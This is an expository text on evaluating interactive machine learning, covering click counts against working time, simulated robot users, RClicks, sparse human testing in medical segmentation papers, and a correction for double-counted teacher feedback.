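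Halving the number of clicks may not halve the annotation time. Benenson, Popov and Ferrari (2019), in *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators*, had 100 full-time annotators correct masks for 2.5 million objects in photographs. Each mask went through up to three rounds, with at most four clicks per round. Annotators spent about 4 seconds on a mask even when they decided it needed no clicks. Otherwise, the first click came after about 8 seconds, and each further click took about 3. By these figures, going from two clicks to one cuts the time from about 11 seconds to 8, or by about a quarter.

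Clicks also became slower as the masks improved. The average round took 10.8 seconds at first and 11.9 by the third, probably because the remaining errors were smaller. Rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three. Benenson and colleagues suggest this is because large errors are quick to spot, while someone who stops at three clicks has to decide not to use the fourth.

The main result is that corrected masks took 34 seconds per object, compared with 108 seconds for drawing polygons by hand, and were slightly more accurate. The 34 seconds was measured, but the 108 seconds is an estimate based on the speed of an earlier project, so the same people didn't try both methods.

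The learner's speed can be misleading in the same way as a click count. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* reports a further test of Crayons in which ten users finished the skin task in three to four minutes with an algorithm that generalised better but took longer to train. They needed more than ten minutes with the algorithm that was faster to train, apparently because they had to make more corrections.

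### Simulated teachers

Most researchers who count clicks don't collect them from people. They use a program that already has the correct mask, which Marinov, Jäger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Interactive Segmentation of Medical Images*, call a robot user. The standard version works like this:

1. The model produces a mask.
2. The program compares it with the correct mask and finds the largest area of error.
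3. It clicks on the point in that area furthest from the edges, and labels it as object or background.
4. The model updates the mask, and the process repeats until the mask is good enough or the clicks run out.

Simpler robot users place all their clicks at once, without looking at the model's errors. Others click at random places within the errors.

Simulated users help researchers train, test and compare interactive segmentation models. Training a model to respond to clicks takes far more clicks than people could supply. Researchers also can't test one model with corrections people made to another, because each click depends on the mask the model has just produced. Benenson and colleagues used a simulation to compare designs, and showed that about nine clicks improve a mask more when the model updates after every three than when it receives all nine at once.

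The results depend on how carefully the robot user works. Benenson and colleagues scored masks by intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. When they randomly shifted the simulated clicks, typically by about 3 pixels, the final score fell by 3%, and at 6 pixels it fell by 7%. When the robot user ignored errors smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, as a person in a hurry might, the score fell by 8%. They note that such choices could easily explain a 5% difference between two published systems. In the comparisons of feedback for agents, all the feedback also came from a program that knew the right answer.

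In *RClicks*, Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption about where people click. They showed online workers a picture, then the part to select, shown on a grey background, then the picture again, and asked them to click on that part. They collected 475,544 clicks on five sets of images, and used the clicks on part of the largest set to train a model that predicts where people would click in a new image. For 55% of the test images, the model's simulated clicks were statistically indistinguishable from real ones. A simpler method that favoured points far from the edges did so for only 14%.

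They then tested existing segmentation models with the more realistic clicks. Reaching an IoU of 90% took 5% to 29% more clicks than with the standard robot user, depending on the model and the images. This difference can change which model looks better. On one set of images, the published averages imply that two models would each need about 4.3 standard clicks, but they needed 5.5 and 4.8 realistic ones. The position of the clicks also mattered, and clicking in the places people choose least often raised the number needed by 3% to 79%, depending on the model, compared with clicking in the places they choose most.

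Even these clicks are probably better feedback than most people would give. Antonov and colleagues told people which part to click on, so the study measures where people click once they know about an error, not whether they would have noticed it. They also discarded clicks that fell well outside the target. They didn't time anyone using the models, so the 5% to 29% difference is in clicks, not working time.

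### How few studies test people

Marinov and colleagues looked at 121 deep-learning methods for interactive segmentation of medical images, published between 2016 and mid-2023. Many of the papers reported Dice, another measure of overlap, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas.

| What the papers did | Papers, out of 121 |
|---|---|
| Compared the method with no earlier work | 46 |
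| Compared it only with interactive methods not trained on medical images | 37 |
| Compared it only with methods from before deep learning | 6 |
| Reported how long people took | 17 |
| Reported Dice after a set number of clicks | 10 |
| Reported Dice as the only measure of accuracy | 29 |

The 89 papers (74%) in the first three rows did not compare their method with any other interactive deep-learning method trained on medical images. A hospital choosing between two such methods would usually find no study that had tested both. Marinov and colleagues suggest that researchers may not have known about each other's work, and that the field had no agreed test. The code for many of the methods is public, so researchers could still run some of the missing comparisons.

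Only 14% of the papers reported people's working time, although saving that time is the usual reason for building these tools. Nineteen papers reported two overlap scores, Dice and IoU, but neither measures working time, and for a single mask each can be calculated from the other. If two 100-pixel masks share 80 pixels, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%, and Dice is 160/200, or 80%.

Researchers in human-computer interaction test their systems with people more often, but their studies can be very small. In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018) reviewed 19 systems from that field and from data visualisation, because they expected researchers there to look beyond the algorithm. Ten papers had user studies, nine had case studies or example scenarios, and two had observational studies; some used more than one method. One user study, on searching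 rugby videos, had three participants.

Some tasks also have no correct answer to test against. ReGroup, one of the 19 systems, helps people create groups of friends on a social network, and only the user can say who belongs in a group. So its developers compared it with searching by name or scrolling through a list, and measured how long people took and how large their groups were. Because they tested groups of different sizes, they found that searching or scrolling worked well for small groups, while ReGroup was better for large and varied ones.

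Another common approach is to remove one part of a system and see whether people do worse. Boukhelifa and colleagues describe a study in which 300 participants explored census data with or without a program's suggestions about what to explore. People performed significantly better with the suggestions. Because the study removed only the suggestions, it could show that they were responsible, which a comparison with a completely different tool could not have done.

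### Counting the same evidence twice

A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training data that don't hold elsewhere, and interactive learning also has its own form of this problem. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) explain how it arises in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. The program shows the teacher something it found in the training data, the teacher takes this into account when giving feedback, and the learner then treats the feedback as new, independent evidence.

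For example, suppose a learner predicts product ratings from the words in reviews. From its training data, it calculates an 80% probability (odds of 4 to 1) that the word "heavy" is relevant. It shows this figure to a teacher who has no opinion and answers "80%". If the learner treats the answer as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and the probability rises to 94% even though the teacher has added no information.

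The correction is to work out what the teacher must have known in addition to what the program showed. Daee and colleagues assume that the teacher combines the two by the rules of probability:

odds from the teacher's own knowledge = odds in the answer / odds on display

For the teacher who repeated "80%", this gives 4/4 = 1, so the learner's estimate stays at 80%. If another teacher answers "90%", or odds of 9 to 1, their own knowledge contributes a factor of 9/4 = 2.25. The learner multiplies its original odds of 4 by 2.25 and gets odds of 9, or 90%. Without the correction, it would have multiplied 4 by 9 and reached 97%.

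They tested this with 500 Amazon reviews of kitchen products. Participants used sliders to say how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant to the star rating. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the learner's own estimates for the other. The researchers excluded three of the 48 participants for skipping most questions or finishing too quickly, which left groups of 23 and 22. The table shows the average squared error of the predicted ratings on 4,649 other reviews, so lower is better.

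| | No feedback | Feedback as given | Feedback after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders started at zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | Not tested |
| Sliders started at the learner's estimates | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

The correction increased the benefit of the feedback by about 43%, from 0.091 to 0.130, and improved the predictions for all 22 people. There are also signs that the learner's estimates influenced people's answers. The learner estimated a 20% chance that "heavy" was relevant. People who saw that figure answered 36% on average, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

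The correction may not work for the reason the researchers give, which is that it removes double counting. The answers of people who never saw the learner's estimates still had a correlation of 0.33 with them, presumably because a word like "great" matters both in people's judgment and in the data. In the group that saw the estimates, the correlation was 0.46, and the correction reduced it to about zero. Removing only the influence of seeing the estimates should have left it nearer 0.33, so the correction may have removed some genuine agreement as well. In addition, 10 of the 22 people said they had not paid much attention to the estimates, yet the correction improved their predictions too, though they may have been influenced without noticing. The researchers could check by applying the same correction to the 23 people who never saw the estimates. If it improved those predictions as well,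 double counting could not be the whole explanation.

Holding back test data doesn't prevent the problem if the teacher sees the test results during the session. A teacher who keeps adjusting the model until its score on those examples rises is using them as training data, even if the learner never trains on them directly. Researchers need a separate set of examples that nobody looks at until the teacher has finished.
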